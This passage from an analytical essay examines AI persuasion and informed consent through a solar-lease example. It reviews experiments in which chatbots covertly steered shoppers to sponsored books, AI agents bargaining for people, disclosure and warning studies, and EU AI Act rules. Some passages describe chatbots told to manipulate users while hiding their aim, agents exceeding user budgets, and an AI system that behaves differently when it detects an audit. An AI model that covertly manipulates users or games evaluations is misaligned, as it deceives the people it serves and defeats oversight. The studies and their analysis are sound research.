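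It is easiest to measure whether AI makes people's beliefs more accurate when a question has a correct answer. The conspiracy experiments and the quiz experiment with Claude show that AI can make beliefs more or less accurate depending on its instructions. For ordinary use, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), whom Hackenburg and colleagues cite, report that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. But there is no correct level of agreement with a policy, so researchers would have to test people's knowledge of the relevant facts before and after the conversation.

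There is less reason to think that people persuaded by AI have seen both sides, since the AI in most of these experiments was instructed to argue for one. Lisa Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, says that democratic persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Someone who hears thirty accurate claims in favour of a policy may learn a lot about it and still not know why anyone opposes it. A simple test would be to ask listeners for the best argument against the position they now hold and compare their answers with those of people who had not talked to the AI.

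There is a little evidence on whether people can assess a case. After the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers gave participants a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief to about 6 points below where it had started. So people could use evidence against the theory once they had it, but they had not thought of it themselves during the first conversation. Researchers could test this ability more directly by showing people new true and false claims on the same subject and checking whether the conversation had made them better at telling which were true.

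None of these measures would be enough for the solar lease unless it covered the right facts. The householder could remember all forty of the seller's true statements, name a few drawbacks of solar panels, and still believe that the lease costs $21,600.

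## What happens when AI systems sell to people or bargain for them

A seller needs customers to choose its product, so tests of what people know and believe are only indirect evidence of how a householder would decide on a lease. Two studies from April 2026 examined situations closer to the householder's. In one, chatbots helped people choose a book while secretly favouring some titles. In the other, AI systems bought and sold people's belongings for them.

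### Secretly sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant searched a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average, and chose one to receive afterwards. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it showed them as sponsored. There were five versions of the shop:

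- **Search:** an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first.
- **Neutral chat:** a chatbot showed sponsored books first but used each book's standard description.
- **Persuasion:** a chatbot had instructions to push people strongly towards sponsored books without revealing that it was doing so.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants got a warning that it would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.
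- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to be subtle enough that nobody would notice.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the shop had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
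|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. More than half of those who chose one in the persuasion group would therefore probably have chosen an unsponsored book with the neutral chatbot. The experiment used five models from different companies, and none was significantly more persuasive than the others.

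Most people in the persuasion group never suspected anything. The few who did identified the books the chatbot had favoured with about 80% accuracy. Telling the chatbot to be subtle reduced its success by about a third, but people then noticed bias hardly more often than they did on the search page.

### What the label changed

The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, but this difference could be due to chance. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, the true effect could range from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The two groups also came from separate experiments run about two weeks apart. Labelling may help somewhat, but people who saw the label and warning still clearly chose sponsored books more often than those using the neutral chatbot.

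Only 39.9% of the group shown sponsorship labels reported any bias. The other 60% may still have noticed the label, because the question asked about "bias", and someone can see that a book is sponsored and still think the chatbot recommended it fairly. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that the label told people that a book was sponsored without helping them recognise the chatbot's arguments as promotion. The chatbots also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

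### Praising one book and neglecting the rest

The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and giving them short, flat descriptions. In the persuasion group, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The researchers did not vary the tactics at random, so the chatbots may have used them more in conversations that were already likely to succeed.

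These chatbots presented themselves as shopping assistants, so people could reasonably expect more candour from them. On the fair-dealing view, the unlabelled versions therefore misled people even where every sentence was true. They were also less honest than the solar seller. Outright fabrication was rare, but the chatbots often made claims about a sponsored book's reputation that the catalogue didn't support.

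The experiment comes close to a test for manufactured consent. Changing the chatbot's messages clearly changed what many people chose. Nobody tested what participants understood about the books, but sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the rest, and their merits can't explain the extra 34 points. A reader might have had a good reason to want the book the chatbot praised, but could have had an equally good reason to want another if the chatbot had praised that one.

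### Whether keeping the book shows that the consent was sound

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them about the experiment, including which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

In one of the three persuasion groups, 37.6% of people initially kept their chosen book instead of taking cash, and 32.4% did so after they learned the truth in a debriefing. The rate also fell by about 5 points in the other two persuasion groups, but by only 1.2 points in the search group. Before the debriefing, people in the persuasion groups had kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced "genuine conviction", since people who had merely given in would have abandoned their choice when offered cash.

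Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it after learning how the chatbot had influenced them. This is some evidence that their consent was sound, since Tarsney's test is whether people would endorse a choice once they were better informed.

However, the fall of 5 points is a share of the whole group, most of whom had already taken the dollar. About 152 of the 404 people in the persuasion group first turned down the dollar to keep their book, and 26 of them (17%) switched to cash when they learned the truth, compared with about 8% in the search group. Five people in each group switched the other way. These figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and may have had less reason to reconsider.

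The size of the cash offer also matters. Before learning of the sponsorship, over 60% of the persuasion group preferred $1 to a book they had just chosen. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the cash. Few participants were strongly attached to their books, so the test is weak evidence of how people would feel about a commitment of $26,600.

The biggest problem with the test is that the chatbot moved people from one book to another, but the debriefing let them choose only between their book and a dollar. Someone might prefer the sponsored book to $1 and still wish they had picked the thriller that the chatbot described in one dull line. A better test would show participants the same books with neutral descriptions and let them choose again. If the share choosing sponsored books fell from 61% to around 27%, we could conclude that many people did not endorse the choice the chatbot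 had led them to make.

If the share stayed high, persuasion might have changed what people wanted. That may be harmless with novels, since a friend's enthusiasm can make us want to read a book we then enjoy. A householder might come to love the idea of solar panels too, but this would not change how much the panels saved.

I think the debriefing shows that persuaded readers were about as content with their books as other readers. It does not show that their consent was informed. Choosing the sponsored books at random also kept the experiment fairly harmless, because those books were as good as the others on average. Outside the experiment, a company may pay to promote a product because it is overpriced.

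### What records of real shopping show

It is hard to tell how often chatbots persuade real shoppers. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, cites a survey in which about 57% of American AI users said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and about the same share said a chatbot had put them off a purchase. Respondents were recalling all their chatbot use, so the figures don't show what happens in a typical conversation.

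Tannenbaum, who works for a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers, examined 67 real conversations about purchases. The assistant suggested products or places to buy them in 52, and never advised anyone to give up or postpone a purchase. Only 18 conversations included a later message from the user about the same purchase, and none recorded a decision about whether to buy. The sample is small, and a single AI assistant labelled the conversations without an independent check. Still, the study illustrates why outsiders can't measure this kind of influence from chat logs alone. They would also need sales records, which the companies hold.

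### Anthropic's market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI systems represented both sides of each sale. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted it to bargain. Their AI agents then advertised and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting them. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard that the buyer already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods.

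Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | About two more per person |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
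| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, which could be chance |
| Fairness of deals, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly 12% to 13% of that on each deal. Some differences were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another.

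The fairness scale runs from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. The near-identical averages therefore suggest that people thought both agents' deals were fair. An average near 4 could also come from a mix of deals, some favouring buyers and others favouring sellers, although Anthropic reports that people were broadly satisfied.

The evidence that people didn't notice their disadvantage is weaker than the evidence that they had one. In the survey, employees saw what they would have bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With only 28 people, we might see that split whether many of them could tell the difference or none could, so the survey could easily have missed a real preference. The losses were also small.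 Each person made about five deals, so losing a few dollars on each may not have mattered much to them.

The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered. They traded partly with the company's money, and some wanted to be nice to their colleagues. Anthropic also made both models, designed the experiment and analysed the results, and the finding that the better model gets better deals suits a company that sells AI models. Independent research is therefore useful here.

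### Bargaining between unequal agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine older models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. They gave the buyer's agent the retail price and a budget, but gave only the seller's agent the wholesale cost. When both sides used the same strong model, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. Compared with that discounted price, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more when the strong model was selling, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less when it was buying.

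The buyers may have lost less because even a strong buyer got only a 6% discount from a strong seller, so a weak buyer that never paid above the retail price could not do much worse. But some did pay more, after they told the seller's agent their budget early in the conversation and the seller raised its price to match. Others ignored the limits their users had set. One small model agreed to deals over budget about 12% of the time.

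*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations in which newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over a supply contract. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the most capable group in none.

More capable models did not always get the larger share of a good deal. When different companies' best models bargained with one another, Google's kept 48% of the gains as a seller, while Alibaba's kept only 27%. This complicates the lesson of Project Deal, because someone choosing an agent can't reliably predict from its general ability how well it will bargain against another company's model.

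The two studies also differ on the effect of instructions. Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect. In Liang and Xu's experiment, how patient an agent was told to be affected who got the larger share more than anything else the researchers varied. One possible reason is that Liang and Xu's agents knew each other's level of patience, whereas in Anthropic's study an employee's request to "negotiate hard" was private and concerned only style.

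These two independent studies support Anthropic's finding that a weaker agent can cost its user money. They can't confirm its claim that the user won't notice, because neither study involved people who could be pleased or disappointed with the result.

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that differences in the quality and number of people's agents could leave weaker parties with worse outcomes. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) raises the same concern but notes that agents could also reduce online platforms' power over their users. It mentions proposals to give everyone a basic agent, or to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability would be difficult in the solar market, because the company would have to agree to use a less capable sales agent or the householder would have to find a better one.

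### Why the power to refuse protects people less than it seems

The ability to refuse a bad deal protects people in unequal bargains only if they can recognise one. In the book experiment, most people whom the chatbot steered did not notice. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger agent did. The buyers in Akerlof's car market at least know that sellers have better information, and hotel guests eventually see the charge for parking, but a person who sells a bike for $38 may never learn that a better agent would have got $65. Anthropic could see the difference only because it ran the market several times.

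Also, the power to refuse protects people only against deals that are worse for them than no deal. Suppose the bike's owner would accept anything over $30 and the buyer would pay up to $70. At $38, the owner gains $8 and the buyer gains $32. The owner is better off selling, so the deal passes the economist's test even though the buyer gets 80% of the benefit. To get a better price, the owner would have to hold out, which is risky without some idea of what the buyer would pay.

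Delegating to an agent may make refusal even rarer. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which update their estimates as they learn more, in the same game. The language models accepted most offers, while the Bayesian agents frequently rejected them. An agent that accepts nearly every offer gives the other side little reason to make better ones.

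Customer ratings might not expose the problem either. In the book experiment, people who used the persuasive chatbot rated their experience 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the search page. A shop that steered its customers this way might get better reviews than a rival that offered only a search page.

The freedom to refuse still offers some protection. Even when the chatbot pushed hardest, 39% of participants chose an unsponsored book. People would probably be more careful with a fifteen-year solar lease than with a free book, and might ask for several quotes. But a solar company could not defend its contracts just by pointing out that customers were free to refuse and seemed happy.

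The householder could also have their own agent negotiate the lease. They would be delegating part of the decision, so they would need some idea of how good the agent was, which Anthropic's employees did not have. On payments of $26,600, they would lose about $530 if a weak agent cost them 2%, as in the study by Zhu and colleagues, or about $3,200 if it cost them 12%, as in Project Deal. But even a fairly weak agent could probably add up the payments correctly, so the householder would at least know what the lease cost.

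## Whether disclosure, warnings and independent advice restore informed consent

An agent that can add up the payments provides most of what the understanding view requires, but the other views imply different remedies. On the fair-dealing view, the seller should disclose more, perhaps including its goal. On the manipulation view, people need to recognise persuasion when it happens, or the law needs to ban the worst kinds. If the gap between the parties is itself the problem, the householder needs more time or a more capable ally. Disclosure and warnings are the easiest of these remedies to test, and two papers from August and September 2026 report direct tests.

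### Saying what the system is, and saying what it wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They introduced the chat as outreach from a campaign, and told the chatbot to persuade with facts and to hide that it was doing so. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but participants saw one of three things:

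- **No disclosure:** an ordinary chat window.
- **AI label:** a card that stayed on screen for at least ten seconds and explained that the other party was an AI chatbot, followed by a banner throughout the chat.
- **Intent disclosure:** the same card, which also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its aim. The banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion.

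| Group | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (pp) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| Intent disclosure | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference. The researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. It probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI, as 98% to 99% did in every group. A label might matter more on a forum like r/ChangeMyView, where users mistook AI accounts for people.

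Disclosing intent cut the shift roughly in half. People who saw the disclosure argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though they were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, and didn't end the conversation early.

The disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to hide the aim, and the experiment can't separate their effects. I suspect the orders caused part of the drop in persuasion, because they are a reason to distrust the chatbot whatever its aim. A company that was open about its aim would have no such orders to reveal, so its disclosure might reduce persuasion by less.

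Companies also have little reason to volunteer this information. Participants who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A solar company that disclosed its intent could therefore lose customers to one that didn't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that a company could also misreport its purpose, and they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

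### A short warning about AI in general

A warning can come from someone other than the persuader. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, the first on housing policy and the second on fifteen political questions. The AI usually argued against the participant's existing view. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences warning that language models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

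Overall, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which position the AI would argue for, but this more specific warning did not differ significantly from the general one. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5.

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the effect was smaller in absolute terms than the percentage suggests. Pooled across both experiments, it was about 2 points, compared with almost 7 for intent disclosure in the UK. On the other hand, some of the change in people's views may not have been persuasion. Someone who gives an extreme answer once tends to give a milder one next time, and a warning can't prevent that. If 2 points of an 8-point change came from this drift, a warning that cut the total to 4 would have cut the persuasion from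 6 points to 2.

Together, the experiments suggest that people know when they are talking to an AI but don't think of it as favoring a side. Telling them it is an AI adds nothing, but reminding them that its answers may be one-sided seems to help, even if nobody tells them which side the answers favor.

### Why a label did so little for shoppers

This makes the online bookshop result puzzling. A warning and sponsorship labels there lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance.

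The results may conflict less than they seem to. The persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by about 34 percentage points, and the estimate of the label's effect was imprecise enough that the label could have lowered that share by 15 points. That would be 44% of the chatbot's effect, within the range Orchinik and Rand found for their warnings. But the best estimate is about 17%, so some of the difference between the results probably still needs explaining.

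One possible explanation is that online shoppers have stopped paying attention to the word "Sponsored" because they see it so often. AI warnings are still new, but they would become just as familiar if every chatbot carried one, and people might then ignore them too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect of their disclosure might weaken with repetition.

The label may also have drawn readers' attention to the wrong descriptions. The chatbots succeeded partly by describing the other books dully, and a label on one book doesn't warn readers about how the others are described. The warning in the American experiments, however, did mention selective information.

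Part of the difference could come from how the researchers measured persuasion. People who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may not want to admit that it did. It is harder to hide the chatbot's influence when choosing a book to take home. Orchinik and Rand included a donation decision with real money in their first experiment, but they averaged it with four questions about attitudes.

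The explanation I find most convincing is a fourth one, that shoppers had little information apart from what the chatbot told them. Someone who distrusts an argument about housing can keep their old opinion, but a shopper who distrusts the chatbot still has to pick a book, and much of what they know about the books came from the chatbot. Researchers could test this by showing some shoppers neutral descriptions alongside the chatbot's. If the label worked much better for those shoppers, the lack of other information was probably the problem.

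The householder can stay with their existing electricity supplier, so a warning might help them more than it helped the readers. It would help less if they had already decided to get solar panels and were relying on the chatbot to choose between leases.

### Whether people become more discerning or only more resistant

Halving the effect of persuasion is not obviously an improvement, because the persuader may be right. Suppose an AI seller offers a good lease to 100 householders and a bad lease to another 100, and persuades 40 in each group to sign. A warning could halve the total number of signatures by deterring 20 people in each group, or by deterring all 40 who would have signed the bad lease.

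| | Sign the good lease | Sign the bad lease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Warning that makes people more discerning | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Warning that makes people more resistant | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The discerning householders avoid 36 bad leases and miss 4 good ones, while the resistant ones avoid 20 bad leases and miss 20 good ones. Both groups turn down 40 leases, so an experiment that reported only the totals could not distinguish them. The political experiments have much the same problem, because most of the issues they used had no correct answer. Orchinik and Rand leave the question to future research.

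The evidence on whether disclosure makes people more discerning or just more resistant in general is limited and mixed. In the UK, people who saw the intent disclosure reported looking for flaws in the arguments, but both discerning people and people who had already decided not to change their minds might do that. The disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, and the American warnings worked about equally well across topics. This looks more like general resistance, since we would expect discerning people to resist weak arguments more than strong ones. But the British estimate for each issue draws partly on the average across all issues, and the American estimates were too noisy to show modest differences between topics.

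Orchinik and Rand also found that the warning did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. But participants could still have discounted everything this particular chatbot told them, including the parts that were true.

The conspiracy-theory experiments could be adapted to test whether a warning makes people more discerning, because the truth is usually clear in those cases. Researchers could give people the same warning before an AI argues for a false theory and before it argues against one. If the warning made people more discerning, it would reduce the AI's persuasiveness much more when the AI argued for the false theory.

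It matters for consent which of these happens, but even in the better outcome, the householder does not learn from a warning that $21,600 is the wrong total. Those who sign despite the warning may still be making the same mistake, and if so, their consent is no better on the understanding view. On the fair-dealing view, disclosing intent improves the seller's position even if it changes nobody's mind, because the householder can no longer complain that the seller hid its purpose.

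### What EU law requires of the seller

The label that made no difference in the British experiment is much like the disclosure companies must make in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a sentence buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, but one prominent notice before the first exchange usually is. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people are easier to mislead, as with financial advice.

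Companies don't have to give the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly and would not let a company rely on it for a chatbot that children or elderly people might use. Since nearly all participants in the British experiment recognised the AI without help, the duty mainly protects a small, possibly vulnerable minority.

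The guidelines also require AI agents that act for someone, for example by negotiating or concluding contracts, to disclose whom they are acting for. A householder who learns that the chatbot is acting for the solar company can guess that its purpose is to get a signature, which is part of what intent disclosure would tell them. They still wouldn't learn how it chooses its messages.

If the householder lived in the EU, the seller could probably meet the disclosure requirement by adding one line at the top of the chat identifying itself as the solar company's AI. The householder had deliberately opened a chat with an AI seller, so that line would be unlikely to affect their decision.

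Article 5(1)(a) of the same Act is much stricter. It bans some manipulative AI systems outright, and has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator. All of its conditions have to hold at once:

| Condition | Whether the solar lease meets it |
|---|---|
| A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, because every statement was true but the system chose each one for its predicted effect |
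| The techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Yes, if the messages caused the wrong total and the householder would have refused at the right one |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful, because the expected loss of $4,600 is about $26 a month |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) interpret several of these conditions broadly. The manipulation need not be intentional, so a company could not excuse itself because its system had learned the tactics in training. An informed decision requires knowledge of the options, the risks and benefits, and even the AI system's possible effects on the person's own behaviour, which is more than most disclosure rules require. Lawful persuasion includes explaining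 what the system is trying to do, which this seller did not do.

The harm condition is the main obstacle. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Fifteen years is a long time, and $26 a month matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. But the Commission also wants the effect on each individual to be significant, so a company could not break the rule merely by costing very many people a little money each. It also favours a narrow reading of the bans, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

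I think this ban probably would not cover the seller. That may be reasonable for a rule with such heavy fines, but it means a company can impair people's ability to make an informed decision without breaking the rule, as long as none of them loses too much.

Ordinary EU consumer law looks more promising for the householder because it does not require significant harm. As the Commission explains, the EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if the trader presents it in a way that distorts a decision, and a regulator has to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's choice. The company would reply that an average consumer who reads "2.9% a year" knows that the payments will rise. The average-consumer test is also hard to apply to a seller that writes a different message for each customer.

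The EU's rules on political advertising, in Regulation 2024/900, come closest to intent disclosure. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise them, political advertisements must be labelled as such and name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to target people, it must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. The regulation does not cover AI chatbots or the sale of a solar lease. But a similar rule for sales would require the seller to tell the householder something that neither Article 50 nor a general warning would reveal, such as "We are mentioning power cuts because your past messages suggest that you worry about them."

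### Time to reconsider

Consumer law already gives some buyers time to change their minds. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets most people who buy online withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule gives people three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes. It does not cover sales made entirely online, so it would not help someone who signed a lease in a chat.

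A delay could weaken persuasion about as much as disclosure does. In the large British experiments on political persuasion, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the 12.6-point shift among people who saw no disclosure faded at the same rate, about 5 points would be left, slightly less than the 6.3 points that remained after intent disclosure. Nobody knows how much would fade in 14 days. People may also forget good reasons for signing.

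But a right to cancel works only if people use it. A householder who still believes the total is $21,600 has no particular reason to look at the lease again, and the seller can send reassuring messages in the meantime. Two changes would help:

- Halfway through the period, the company would have to send a single page showing the total payments next to the likely savings.
- The lease would take effect only if the householder confirmed it at the end of the period, without having heard anything else from the seller.

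Under the usual rule, a householder who does nothing is bound by the lease, but a requirement to confirm would release them. Some people who wanted panels would forget to confirm, and everyone would have to wait longer. Those drawbacks seem minor for a fifteen-year commitment, though requiring confirmation would be absurd for a burst pipe repair. A householder who confirmed after seeing $26,600 next to $22,000 would have a good reason of their own for signing, or at least know what it was costing them.

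### Advisers with a duty of loyalty

Many householders would use that time to ask a chatbot for a second opinion. The advice would be useful unless the company behind the chatbot earned a commission on solar leases. A duty of loyalty would make the company behind an AI adviser a fiduciary to the user, as a solicitor is to a client.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for online companies that hold people's data, which he calls information fiduciaries. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company whose profits come from advertising can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. This is a good reason to make the duty specific. The company behind the adviser could not accept commission from the solar firm or train the adviser to produce signatures, and the adviser would have to recommend against any lease it expected to lose the household money. Requiring only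 that the commission be disclosed would be much weaker, judging by the sponsored books.

Disloyalty would be hard to prove from a single conversation, since an adviser can favour a product just by describing it more warmly. But an auditor could detect it without following the adviser's reasoning. Suppose the auditor had records from 200 households, all of which had leased panels and half of which had saved money. The auditor could ask the adviser about each household twice, once with a commission available and once without. If the adviser recommended the lease to 100 households without a commission and 140 with one, the commission would be influencing its advice.

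This test could fail if the adviser behaved differently when it recognised an audit. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that stops its undesired behaviour during an evaluation and resumes it afterwards. Auditors would therefore also need some real conversations, which are harder to compare. A loyal adviser can also be wrong. In the lease example, an adviser that recommended the lease to the wrong 100 households would still pass the test for loyalty.

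It is reasonable to hold an AI system to an adviser's duty if it presents itself as an adviser, even if its owner also sells panels. Extending the duty to every AI seller would go too far, because a seller that had to put the buyer first could hardly ask for a profitable price.

### An AI adviser of one's own

The most ambitious remedy is to give the householder an AI adviser about as capable as the seller's system. It could read the lease in seconds, point out that the seller had listed eight advantages and no drawbacks, and ask for the projected savings, which the householder hadn't thought to request. It would also make it easy to slow the conversation down, because it could work through the seller's forty facts while the householder did something else.

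Good advice might not undo the persuasion, just as a solicitor's explanation may not free a client from her husband's influence. A householder already excited about panels might ask the adviser only how to sign up. The adviser would be more useful if it saw the offer before the householder did.

Having the two systems deal directly with each other would avoid this problem but somewhat reduce transparency. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Article 50 does not cover exchanges between AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. The householder's agent would have to identify itself to the householder at key steps, including when it relied on information from another AI system. But nobody would have to show the householder the exchange in which the systems settled the price.

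A more serious objection is that the householder can't judge the adviser any better than they can judge the seller. They don't know how the adviser reaches its conclusions or whether it bargains well. Employees with weaker agents in Anthropic's market did not seem to notice their disadvantage. If the problem was the reasoning gap between the householder and the seller, an equally wide gap now exists between the householder and the adviser.

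The seller profits if the householder signs, but an adviser paid a flat fee by the householder does not. The householder can also choose the adviser before any particular sale, use it for many decisions and leave it if it does badly. A company that sells each household only one lease is under much less pressure to serve it well.

Some of the adviser's work is also easy to check. A householder may not think of multiplying each year's payments by 1.029, but once the adviser gives a total of $26,600, they can verify it with a calculator or ask the seller to confirm it. They can't easily verify a claim that this is the best lease available, or that the seller would accept $105 a month. So the adviser can correct the wrong total, but the householder has to trust it on predictions and bargaining.

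A second adviser would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If each gave bad advice 10% of the time, both would be wrong about the same lease only 1% of the time. But if both ran on the same underlying model, they might make nearly all the same mistakes, and their agreement would reassure the householder but add little protection. The same problem arises if the adviser and the seller share a model, since whatever led the seller to make its case may also lead the adviser to accept it.

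The householder could also test the adviser by asking about something they already know, such as what they spent on electricity last year and why it went up. That would catch an incompetent adviser more easily than a disloyal one.
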